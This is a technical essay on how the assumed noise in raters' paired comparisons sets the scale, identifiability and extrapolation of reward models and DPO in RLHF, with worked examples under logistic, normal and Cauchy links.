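# How assumed rater noise determines the scale and extrapolation of learned rewards

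## How comparisons between answers become a numerical reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but people can tell a better answer from a worse one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one of several stages that follow a model's initial training. The judgments usually come as comparisons, in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. But training needs a number for every answer, including answers no one has read. To turn comparisons into numbers, developers use a statistical model of how people choose, and any such model includes an assumption about how people err.

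### The pipeline

A language model that can already follow instructions writes two answers to a prompt, and a rater (usually a person, sometimes another language model) marks the better one. Developers then train a reward model on many of these choices. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer.

The fitting method is maximum likelihood. The two rewards imply a probability for the choice that the rater actually made, and training adjusts the reward model's internal weights until the recorded choices, taken together, come out as probable as possible. In the standard version the loss on one comparison is

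−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The loss depends on the two rewards only through their difference, the reward gap. Suppose 76 of 100 raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2. The average loss per rater is 0.69 at a gap of zero and 0.77 at a gap of 3, and it reaches its minimum of 0.55 at a gap of 1.15. Widening the gap further would reduce the loss for the 76 raters in the majority, but would increase it by more for the other 24.

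Finally, developers train the language model itself against the reward model. The usual name for the model at this stage is the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Training seeks the policy that maximizes

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. It is zero when the policy has not changed, and λ is the amount subtracted from the objective per unit of divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) gave two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It keeps the policy close to answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the policy's answers varied. Without some such constraint,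 training can keep raising the learned reward after the answers have stopped improving, which researchers call overoptimization.

### Raters who see value plus noise

The function σ in the loss is an assumption about raters. It comes from a random utility model, in which each answer has a true value r, the rater perceives that value plus a random error ε, and the rater picks whichever total is higher. Answer 1 therefore wins when r₁ + ε₁ exceeds r₂ + ε₂, or equivalently when the difference in errors, ε₂ − ε₁, is smaller than the reward gap r₁ − r₂. Write s for the noise scale, the spread of that difference in errors, and F for the probability that a difference of unit spread falls below a given number. Then

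P(1 beats 2) = F((r₁ − r₂) / s).

The link function F converts a gap in reward, measured relative to the noise, into a probability of preference. It rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the gap is zero. It is symmetric, with F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so swapping the two answers swaps their probabilities. *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a statistical review by Cattelan (2012), starts from the same general form and obtains the classical models by specifying F. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) does the same when it sets out reward modeling for language models.

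The noise in the formula might be one person's inconsistency from one occasion to the next, or it might be disagreement between people who are each perfectly consistent. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) adopts the second interpretation for language-model data. It assumes that each annotator judges deterministically but with a personal bias, so the randomness comes from which annotator receives the pair. The algebra is the same under both interpretations, but the "true value" averages over a single person's slips in the first and over people who want different things in the second.

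### Normal noise: the Thurstone model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the version with normally distributed noise in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). His examples were lifted weights, shades of gray and handwriting specimens. An observer who compares the same two specimens repeatedly does not always give the same verdict, so Thurstone concluded that the impression a specimen makes must vary. He called the standard deviation of those impressions the discriminal dispersion, and it is larger for an ambiguous specimen than for a clear one.

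The difference between two normal variables is normal. If the two specimens have dispersions d₁ and d₂, and their fluctuations have correlation ρ, the noise scale of the comparison is √(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂). The chance that specimen 1 wins is Φ(gap / noise scale), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Inverting this formula gives Thurstone's law, gap = noise scale × Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the observed share of judgments in favor of specimen 1.

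The law is unusable in its most general form because every new pair can add another unknown correlation. Thurstone therefore listed five cases, most of them progressively simpler. Case II extends the law from one observer to a group of judges, provided the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices". Case III sets the correlation to zero but lets each specimen have its own dispersion, so the noise scale √(d₁² + d₂²) varies from pair to pair. Case V makes all the dispersions equal, so every comparison has the same noise scale, √2 × d.

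Thurstone thought Case V suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and expected Case IV, an approximation for dispersions that differ only modestly, to be more useful, but Case V became the popular one. Most reward models assume the same noise for every answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead returns to Case III, with a reward model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer.

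### Gumbel noise: the Bradley–Terry model

The standard reward model uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one, following the Bradley-Terry model. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Ernst Zermelo described that model in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Originally, each item has a positive strength, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward turns this into the logistic form σ(r₁ − r₂).

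That formula has no explicit noise term, but Thompson and Singh connected it to noise in 1967 using extreme-value distributions. The three-step derivation assumes that each answer's error follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve used to model the largest of many random draws. With scale s, the probability that an error is below x is exp(−e^(−x/s)).

1. Fix the error on answer 1 at x. Answer 1 wins if the error on answer 2 is below x + g, where g is the reward gap, and this has probability exp(−e^(−(x+g)/s)).
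2. Average that probability over all possible values of x. Substituting t = e^(−x/s) reduces the average to the integral of e^(−t) × e^(−t·e^(−g/s)) over t from zero to infinity.
3. The integral equals 1 / (1 + e^(−g/s)), which is σ(g/s).

The difference between two independent Gumbel errors with scale s follows a logistic distribution with the same scale, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes in its account of RLHF. The usual loss function omits s because it sets s to 1.

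Gumbel noise is one of many justifications for the model, and few people would defend it as a finding about raters. Hamilton and colleagues collect more than a dozen others. One, due to I. J. Good, requires only that the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Sun and colleagues say the logistic curve displaced the normal one because it fit the data better and was mathematically convenient. The two curves are close over most of their range, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar. Their judgment is about classical uses of paired comparisons, such as ranking a fixed list of items, and leaves open what happens when the size of the reward feeds into further training.

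### One agreement rate, two gaps

For the pair on which 76% of raters agree, the logistic link gives a gap of ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15. The standard normal link gives 0.71, the point below which a standard normal variable falls 76% of the time. Thurstone's convention uses the spread of a single answer as the unit instead of the spread of the difference between the two answers, which multiplies the normal result by √2 and gives 1.00.

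| Assumption about noise | Unit | Gap at 76% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | logistic scale of 1 | 1.15 |
| Normal (Thurstone Case V) | standard deviation of the difference | 0.71 |
| Normal (Thurstone Case V) | standard deviation for one answer | 1.00 |

Much of the discrepancy arises because the two models use different units. A logistic distribution with scale 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.81. *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) recommends matching the standard deviations before comparing the models, which reduces the logistic gap to 0.64. The remaining difference, 0.64 against 0.71, comes from the shape of the curves, and no single change of units can remove it at every agreement rate.

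The example uses 100 votes on a single pair to observe a 76% agreement rate, but reward-modeling datasets seldom contain repeated votes like these. Sun and colleagues contrast such datasets with a public chatbot leaderboard that had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In typical RLHF data, each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with about N/2 votes. The reward model therefore has to pool information across similar answers, and it estimates the probability for any particular pair from other pairs. The assumed link function affects all of these estimates.

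### Rewards have no zero point

Adding 5 to the reward of every answer leaves the gaps between rewards unchanged, so the predicted choices don't change either. Analysts therefore can't determine this constant from the comparisons and fix it by convention, for instance by making the rewards average zero. Cattelan points out that two people can give identical sets of preferences even though one likes everything on offer and the other dislikes all of it.

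With language models, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting any comparison, because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues proved that such a shift also leaves the optimal policy under a KL penalty unchanged, because the policy only chooses among answers to a given prompt. The missing zero point is therefore harmless for this kind of training, but the unit of reward does affect the result.

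### From reward to policy

For a given reward and a given λ, the best possible policy has an exact formula:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward / λ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. The result is much older than RLHF. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same exponential form through statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it. The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives it in a few lines. For any candidate policy, the penalized objective equals λ log Z minus λ times the KL divergence between the candidate and the policy in the formula. The first term does not depend on the candidate. The divergence is never negative and vanishes only when the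 two policies coincide, so the formula gives the unique optimum.

Training multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(gap / λ), so a modest change in the gap can make a large difference in behavior. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the one that 76% of raters prefer starts out a thousand times less likely than the other. With the same votes and the same penalty on divergence (λ = 0.1), the optimal policy gives the preferred answer about 99% of the time under the logistic gap of 1.15, but only about 54% of the time under the normal gap of 0.71.

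Only the ratio of reward to λ enters the formula, so a developer using the normal reward can recover the 99% by lowering λ from 0.1 to about 0.061. Changing λ corrects for a pure difference of unit, so the raw numbers above are not alarming on their own. It works less well when the rewards also differ in shape. The logistic gap is 1.63 times the normal gap at 76% agreement but 1.98 times at 99%, and a single λ cannot correct for both.

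Sun and colleagues raise a more basic objection, arguing that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would work just as well. This holds for a procedure that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, but not for the KL-penalized optimum, where an increasing transformation can change every answer's probability while preserving the ranking.

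The issue remains when developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, solves the policy formula for the reward, substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry model, and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) tracks the noise scale through that substitution and finds that DPO's main setting equals λ/s. The comparisons provide information only about this ratio, so developers cannot use them to tell noisier raters from a weaker KL penalty.

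How much this matters in practice depends on three questions. The first is what sets the unit of a learned reward. Thurstone, in *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, proposed the spread of the judgments themselves, which would build the raters' consistency into every reward fitted to their choices. The second is what a fitted reward model implies about rare behaviors, where raters have made few or no comparisons or have agreed almost unanimously. The third is how much errors in the assumed noise change the behavior of a policy trained against that reward.

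## Mathematical results: the assumed noise sets the unit of reward

In the simplest case, every rater is equally noisy on every comparison. Answer 1 then beats answer 2 with probability F(gap / s), where s is the constant noise scale. Even unlimited comparisons could not determine the gap and the noise scale separately.

1. Multiply every reward by a positive number c, and multiply s by c as well. Each ratio gap / s stays the same, so every choice probability stays the same.
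2. F is strictly increasing, so each probability p corresponds to exactly one value of gap / s, namely F⁻¹(p). Two sets of rewards that predict the same probabilities must therefore have the same ratios, which makes one set of gaps a constant multiple of the other.

So comparisons identify the ratio gap / s, but not the gap or s separately. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved the first step for a general class of noise distributions and for choices among any number of options. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves the same step for reward models with normal noise.

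By convention, the standard loss function sets the noise scale s to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists this among the assumptions that reduce a more general model to Bradley–Terry. With s set to 1, the learned reward gap equals the true gap divided by the raters' actual noise scale. The unit of reward is therefore the raters' noise scale, so the same true gap produces a different learned gap if the raters are more or less consistent.

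*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which calls the noise scale "temperature", gives an example. If raters label a pair correctly 90% of the time, doubling their noise scale lowers their accuracy to 75%. Halving the reward gap would have the same effect, because halving a logistic gap takes the square root of the odds, which fall from 9:1 to 3:1. A reward model fitted to the noisier labels would learn half the gap, although the answers are no closer in quality than before.

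The unit can come from something other than the assumed noise if the developer has extra information. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) treats a person's reward as a weighted sum of component rewards, with weights that add up to one. Multiplying all the weights by c would break this constraint, so the choices identify both the weights and the noise scale, provided the compared answers differ in enough independent ways. The unit then comes from the component rewards, which must themselves have meaningful units.

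*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds judgments of whether an answer clears each of two fixed thresholds. If the noise is normal, the two clearance rates give the answer's distance from each threshold in units of the noise scale. Subtracting one distance from the other gives the distance between the thresholds in the same units. The developer has fixed that distance in advance, so the noise scale can be calculated. The method also has to assume that raters apply the thresholds consistently.

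### Converting between logistic and normal units

Setting s = 1 also implies noisier raters under the logistic link than under the other link, although Kruzhilov uses the same symbol for both scales. Two different constants are used to convert between the units.

The first, 1.81, matches standard deviations. Yellott gives the variance of Gumbel noise with scale 1 as π²/6. The difference between two independent errors has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is π/√3, or about 1.81.

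The second, 1.60, matches the slopes of the two curves at a gap of zero. The logistic curve's slope there is 1/4 and the normal curve's is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which is larger by a factor of √(8/π), or about 1.60. Kruzhilov gets the same number by comparing the sizes of the two loss functions' gradients at a gap of zero. The results agree because the size of each gradient is the curve's slope divided by its height, and both curves have a height of one half at that point.

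The table shows the agreement rates that each conversion predicts.

| Gap in standard deviations | Normal link | Logistic link, gap × 1.60 | Logistic link, gap × 1.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 69.0% | 71.2% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 83.1% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 96.1% | 97.4% |

The exact ratio between a logistic gap and a normal gap is 1.60 near 50% agreement, passes 1.81 at about 96%, and keeps rising. The constant 1.60 is therefore better for close comparisons and 1.81 for lopsided ones, so anyone who converts a whole set of fitted rewards with one constant is guessing how lopsided the comparisons were.

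### What choices can show about the shape of the noise

Comparisons might determine the shape of the noise even if they don't determine its spread. Yellott worked out to what extent they do for models whose errors are independent and identically distributed across options.

Yellott asked which noise distributions lead to choices that satisfy the choice axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce put forward in 1959. The axiom requires the odds between two options to be the same whatever else is on offer. Equivalently, each option has a positive strength, and people choose it with a probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of the options available. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

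Adams and Messick had already given part of the answer for pairs in 1957, which is that the difference between two noise terms must follow a logistic distribution. Yellott's proof uses the fact that the gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Any model of this class therefore has a rule for predicting how often A beats C from how often A beats B and how often B beats C. If two models have the same rule, their difference distributions must be identical apart from a change of unit.

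Two independent errors with the same Gumbel distribution have a logistic difference, but so do two independent errors from that distribution flipped left to right. In 1964 Laha constructed a third distribution with logistic differences, though its formula fills at least a page and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it. A perfect fit to Bradley–Terry would therefore not show that the noise is Gumbel. This ambiguity doesn't arise with normal noise. By a theorem of Cramér's, two independent errors can have a normal difference only if both are normal, so a perfect fit to Thurstone's Case V would show that the noise is normal.

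The ambiguity doesn't affect a reward model that only predicts pairwise choices, because those depend only on the difference in errors. It starts to matter with a third option. Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and A to C 90% of the time, and are evenly split between B and C. Gumbel noise and flipped Gumbel noise both fit these preferences exactly, so no amount of pairwise data can distinguish them, but they predict different choices when raters see all three answers. With Gumbel noise, the strengths are 9, 1 and 1, so raters choose A with probability 9/11, or 82%. With flipped Gumbel noise, they choose it 85% of the time.

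Yellott proved that Gumbel noise is the only kind that satisfies the axiom once an experiment includes three-way choices as well as pairs. A choice among three options depends on two differences between their noisy values, and both differences include the error on the same option. The joint distribution of the two differences therefore retains information about the noise that is lost in the distribution of a single difference.

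He also found a weaker requirement that implies Gumbel noise. Suppose someone chooses among coffee, tea and milk, and each drink is then replaced with k identical copies. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee shouldn't depend on k. In the model, each drink's value is now added to the largest of its k errors, so the chances stay fixed only if taking the maximum of k errors shifts the distribution without changing its shape. Gumbel noise with scale 1 shifts by ln k, and Yellott proved that no noise in the class other than Gumbel keeps its shape. With noise confined to a finite range, for example, adding copies would eventually make the person choose the highest-valued drink every time.

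*Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) showed that if two models of this class predict the same probabilities for choices among n options, they also predict the same probabilities for complete rankings of those options, so asking raters for full rankings doesn't help distinguish such models. Yellott also pointed out that choices can identify at most the type of noise (normal, Gumbel and so on), never its mean or variance. A developer who collects three-way choices can therefore learn something about the shape of F, but still has to get the unit of reward from outside the choice data.

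### The noise scale inside DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model, so it might appear to avoid the question of units. Kruzhilov's derivation of the ratio λ / s shows where the unit went. Taking logarithms in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, and solving for the reward, gives

r = λ log(new probability / starting probability) + λ log Z.

For two answers to the same prompt, Z is the same and cancels in the subtraction:

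r₁ − r₂ = λΔ,

where Δ is the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of answer 1 over answer 2. Substituting this gap into the logistic link with noise scale s gives

P(1 beats 2) = σ((r₁ − r₂) / s) = σ((λ / s) Δ) = σ(βΔ), with β = λ / s.

DPO users call this setting β, and a β of 0.1 could come from λ = 0.1 with s = 1 or from λ = 0.2 with s = 2. In the standard account of DPO, s is 1 and β is the KL penalty. Kruzhilov notes that the same construction works for normal noise.

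A worked example shows the size of the effect. Let the true gap between two answers be 2, and let λ be 0.5. Raters with a noise scale of 1 prefer the better answer 88% of the time, and raters with a noise scale of 2 prefer it 73% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model that assumes s = 1 learns a gap of 2 from the first group and a gap of 1 from the second. The optimal policy multiplies the odds in favor of the better answer by exp(2 / 0.5), about 55, in the first case, and by exp(1 / 0.5), about 7, in the second. DPO with β = 0.5 has the same two optima. A developer who somehow knew that the second group's noise scale was 2 could set β to 0.25 and get back to 55. (These are ideal solutions. In actual training β also changes the size of each update, as Kruzhilov's training runs show.)

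The noise scale measures how much individual judgments vary, not how uncertain the developer is about the gap. With a million labels from the second group, the developer would know the 73% almost exactly, and the learned gap would still be 1. This weakens the case for defending the smaller number on the ground that less consistent raters deserve less trust. Disagreement among raters may still call for a more cautious policy, but that is a judgment about how to treat disagreement. It would be better for developers to make it openly, by choosing λ, than to let it follow from a convention about s.

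### Holding the policy to a KL budget

The 55 and 7 in the example differ because λ stayed at 0.5 while the unit of reward changed. A developer can instead fix how far the policy may move and let λ adjust.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) analyzes this version of the problem. The policy maximizes average reward subject to a KL budget, which is a fixed limit on its KL divergence from the starting model, averaged over prompts. (The paper's results cover a wider family of divergences.) The solution has the same exponential form as before, with λ set so that the average divergence equals the budget. Multiplying every reward by a also multiplies λ by a, so the ratio of reward to λ stays the same and the policy doesn't change. Adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt doesn't change the policy either, as was true under a KL penalty.

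Suppose the starting model in the example gives the two answers equal probability. With a learned gap of 2 and λ = 0.5, the policy gives the better answer 98.2% of the time, at a divergence of 0.60. With a learned gap of 1 and the same λ, it does so 88.1% of the time, at a divergence of 0.33. A developer with a divergence budget of 0.60 would see that the second policy used little more than half of it and would lower λ to 0.25, which brings the policy back to 98.2%. Kallus shows that the search for λ needs only a sample of prompts, with no further labels, and that the resulting error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

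The invariance holds only if the budget is tight enough that a policy that always gave the highest-reward answer would exceed it. In that case, multiplying the whole reward by one constant is harmless, and much of the worry about fixing s at 1 goes away for anyone who tunes λ to reach a target divergence. The worry remains for anyone who reuses a value of λ or β with a different set of raters. The developer also still has to decide how large the budget should be, which the comparisons do not determine.

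Fixing the KL budget does not correct a bent reward, in which some gaps have grown by a larger factor than others. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, which a misfitted model learns as 0, 1 and 3. If the answers start out equally likely, the correct policy with λ = 1 gives them probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. With the bent reward and the same KL budget, the probabilities are 11%, 21% and 68%. The ranking is unchanged and the difference is small here, but no choice of λ removes it, because λ scales every gap by the same factor. Fitting a logistic link to raters whose noise is normal bends rewards in this way.

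A budget averaged over prompts also fails to correct a factor that varies by prompt. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, each with two equally likely answers and a true gap of 2, but the raters' noise scale s is 1 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. A model that assumes s = 1 on both learns gaps of 2 and 1. The correct policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by 55 on both prompts. With the same average budget of 0.60, the policy based on the learned rewards multiplies them by about 580 on the first prompt and about 24 on the second, so it uses more of the budget where the raters were more consistent. The better answer then appears 99.8% of the time on the first prompt and 96.0% on the second, instead of 98.2% on both.

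A separate budget for each prompt would cancel factors of this kind, because λ could then differ between prompts. But it would also push the policy equally far on prompts where the choice of answer hardly matters, which is partly why the budget is an average.

### When nobody knows the link

The results so far assume that the developer knows F and that only s is unknown. Kallus let F be unknown too, and asked when comparisons identify the best policy for a given KL budget if the link could be any increasing curve. Besides a binding budget and some technical limits on how extreme the rewards can be, his result requires the following.

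- **A common link.** The probability of preferring one answer depends only on the reward gap, through the same curve for every comparison.
- **Coverage.** The comparisons must reach the answers that the starting model can give. Drawing both answers independently from the starting model is enough.
- **A reachable optimum.** The best policy must be one that the model in training can represent.
- **At least three possible answers, compared in a rich enough variety of ways.** For essentially every gap u that occurs and every sufficiently small gap v, some prompt must have three answers separated by u and v, and all three pairs must be able to turn up in the data.

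The last condition identifies the policy. Suppose two different reward functions, each with its own link, fit unlimited comparisons equally well. Then the gaps under one must be an increasing function m of the gaps under the other. Under both reward functions, the gap from answer 1 to answer 3 is the sum of the gaps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. So m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), and the only increasing functions with that property are straight lines through zero. The two reward functions can therefore differ only by one global factor and a constant for each prompt, and under the KL budget neither affects the policy. Yellott's theorem about pairs depends on the same equation.

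With only two possible answers to each prompt, there are no sums of reward gaps to check. The data would then show only the order of the gaps, and a nonlinear transformation of the reward would fit just as well with a suitably altered link. The third answer needed for the check doesn't have to be shown with the other two. Kallus's raters still judge two answers at a time, whereas Yellott's three-way choices present all three together.

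Given this result, the choice between a logistic and a normal link seems to matter less than the conversion tables suggest, but the result assumes unlimited data. In ordinary RLHF datasets, each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so the sums that rule out a bent reward have to come from the model's generalization across similar answers. Kallus proved that several methods for learning a policy without knowing the link approach the right policy as data accumulate, and his simulations give some idea of how they perform with limited data.

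The requirement that the model can represent the best policy also matters in practice. If the model cannot, each of Kallus's methods tends toward its own closest fit, and these fits may differ from one another and may be far from the best policy.

The strongest of the conditions is that all comparisons share a common link. Kallus considered the case where the noise can differ from one comparison to the next, and the only restriction is that raters split evenly between equally good answers. Unlimited data would then show which answer in each pair is better but, without further restrictions on the reward, would give no information about how much better it is.

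## Mathematical results: near-unanimous judgments and answers never compared

Kallus's result assumes unlimited comparisons, but real datasets are limited and provide the least information about the link where raters nearly always agree. If raters split 60 to 40 over two answers, a few hundred labels are enough to estimate the reward gap fairly well, and the usual links give similar values for it. If raters reject an answer 999 times in 1,000, the gap depends heavily on the assumed shape of the noise, even when the rejection rate is known exactly. Many of the answers that a developer most wants a policy to avoid fall into this range.

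### The gap behind 99% agreement

The table compares three links. The third, 1/2 + arctan(t)/π, comes from Cauchy noise, a bell curve with tails so heavy that it has no finite mean. The unit in each column is the gap that produces 75% agreement, which makes the links comparable.

| Agreement | Normal | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
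| 99% | 3.4 | 4.2 | 32 |
| 99.9% | 4.6 | 6.3 | 318 |

The choice of link hardly matters up to 75%, and the normal and logistic links still nearly coincide up to 90%. Beyond that, the links separate according to how fast upsets (judgments in favor of the worse answer) become rare as the gap widens. Each tenfold drop in the upset rate adds about 2.1 to the logistic gap and multiplies the Cauchy gap by ten. The normal gap grows by less each time, by 1.1 between 99% and 99.9% and by 0.9 for the next tenfold drop. *Tail variation and separation in reference-ratio categorical regression* (2026) describes the same contrast using log-odds, which grow in proportion to the gap under the logistic link but only logarithmically under the Cauchy link.

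Kruzhilov sets Cauchy noise aside because, without a finite mean, a noise scale no longer has its usual interpretation. That is a fair reason to treat the last column as an extreme case, but the problem also occurs with noise that has a finite mean. The Student t distributions are a family of bell curves ranging from the Cauchy to the normal. The one with three degrees of freedom has a finite mean and variance, and it still gives gaps of 5.9 at 99% agreement and 13.4 at 99.9%.

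A developer can try to learn the link from the data instead, but its shape far enough out in the tails is still an assumption. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), some of the simulated learners fit a mixture of normal curves to raters whose noise is logistic. Such a mixture can approximate the logistic curve closely, but its tails remain normal, and so lighter than the logistic ones.

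The tails also control how strongly one contrary label affects the fit. Suppose a model has learned a gap of 4, in the table's units, and a rater then picks the worse answer. The slope of the loss, which determines how hard training pulls the gap back, is 2.0 under the normal link, 1.1 under the logistic and 0.24 under the Cauchy. At a gap of zero the three slopes are nearly equal, between 0.54 and 0.64. Kruzhilov derives the general pattern for the first two links: the loss on a badly misranked pair grows with the square of the gap under normal noise, but only in proportion to the gap under logistic noise. A careless label on an obvious pair therefore does the most damage to a model that assumes normal noise. (All of this concerns errors by raters. Heavy-tailed errors in the learned reward itself are a different problem, which arises when developers train a policy against it.)

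### Predicting a comparison nobody made

Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, and nobody has compared A with C. A reward model predicts the missing comparison by adding the two reward gaps. The predicted rate at which raters prefer C to A is 0.5% under the normal link, 1.2% under the logistic and 5.1% under the Cauchy. If raters also prefer C to D 90% of the time, the predicted rates at which they prefer D to A are about 1 in 17,000, 1 in 730 and 1 in 29, respectively.

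In principle, the developer could test the link by collecting the missing comparison between A and C. But 1,000 labels on that pair would contain about 5 upsets under normal noise and 12 under logistic noise, so telling the two apart with any confidence takes roughly a thousand labels on a pair that would normally get one. The Cauchy link would be much easier to rule out, because the expected number of upsets is 51.

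Real preferences may not follow any of these curves. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers in which b beats c 36% of the time and c beats d 6% of the time. Adding the logistic gaps gives b a 3% chance against d, but b actually beats d 98% of the time. The paper uses this case to argue against the logistic link, since the average log-odds favor one group of answers while the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards favor the other. But no other link would help, because the preferences run in a circle (b over d, d over c, c over b) and no single reward function can reproduce a circle.

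Even when the assumed link is right, the prediction can be fragile. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, asked how much the predicted probability for A against C changes when the probability for A against B changes slightly. Write F for the link function, as before, with the noise scale set to 1. Then

P(A beats C) = F( F⁻¹(P(A beats B)) + F⁻¹(P(B beats C)) ).

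Differentiating with respect to P(A beats B) gives a ratio of two slopes of the link:

sensitivity = F′(gap from A to C) / F′(gap from A to B).

Any smooth link flattens at the extremes, so the denominator approaches zero as A's lead over B grows. If C leads B by nearly as much, the gap from A to C stays small and the numerator does not shrink. The ratio can therefore exceed any number. This theorem holds for every smooth, symmetric, strictly increasing link that runs from 0 to 1, including all three in the table.

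In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 2% of the time, so A and C are both far better than B. Under the logistic link, A then beats C 66.9% of the time, and the sensitivity is about 22. If one training run learns a 98.01% chance that A beats B and another learns 99.99%, the first model gives A a 50.1% chance against C and the second gives it 99.5%. (The paper prints 0.96 for the second figure, but its own formula gives 0.995.) The other links behave as follows.

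| Learned P(A beats B) | A beats C, normal | A beats C, logistic | A beats C, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 52.5% |
| 99% | 60.7% | 66.9% | 98.0% |
| 99.99% | 95.2% | 99.5% | 99.99% |

Heavy tails make the prediction more volatile here, where the two steps of the chain run in opposite directions, although they made it more cautious when both steps ran in the same direction.

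The two learned values, 98.01% and 99.99%, look close as percentages, but the first implies 199 times as many upsets as the second. Measured in reward, nothing is amplified, because moving A up by 1 relative to B moves it up by exactly 1 relative to C. A strong conclusion would be justified if the upset rate were known, so this behavior is not in itself a defect in the models. But developers rarely know that rate. If the true rate of agreement is 98.01%, a batch of 100 labels will be unanimous about 13% of the time, and a unanimous batch would not show whether the rate was 98.01% or 99.99%. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning about how precisely a dataset has to measure lopsided pairs before the comparisons it implies can be relied on.

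How often the problem arises depends on which answers are compared. Xu and Kankanhalli give a formula for the share of all possible probability pairs at which the logistic sensitivity exceeds a given level. The share is 7.4% for a sensitivity above 2 and 0.3% for one above 10. These figures treat all probabilities as equally common, but a dataset that compares acceptable answers with dangerous ones would have many more probabilities near 0 or 1.

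Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a trained language model. They generated questions about which of two animals the model prefers, using three animals. The first was preferred to the second in 99% of the training examples comparing them. They varied how often the second was preferred to the third, from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and left out comparisons between the first and the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO three times on each dataset, then asked the model 200 times about each pair of interest. The learned preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the training data. But some of the large swings happened where the formula does not predict high sensitivity, and they suggest that existing biases in the model or difficulties in optimization may explain this. The experiment shows that predictions for an unseen pair can be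 unstable, but gives weaker support to their explanation of the instability.

They propose asking raters to rank three or more answers, because the region of high sensitivity is smaller for the probability of a whole ranking. I would not expect changing the model alone to give much protection, because in their ranking model the probability that one answer places above another is still exactly the Bradley–Terry probability.

 

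### What a unanimous vote can establish

Suppose 20 raters compare two answers and all 20 choose the first. If the true rate of agreement were below 86%, a unanimous result would occur less than 5% of the time. Under the logistic link, this gives a lower confidence limit of 1.8 on the gap. In the units of the first table, the limit is about 1.7 for the logistic link, 1.6 for the normal and 2.1 for the Cauchy, so the lower limit is roughly similar across the three links.

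Unanimous labels set no upper limit on the estimated reward gap. Under the logistic link, the probability of 20 unanimous votes is 70% at a gap of 4, 99% at a gap of 8, and closer still to 100% at any larger gap. Maximum likelihood therefore favors an infinite gap, even though a gap of 80 fits the data barely better than a gap of 8.

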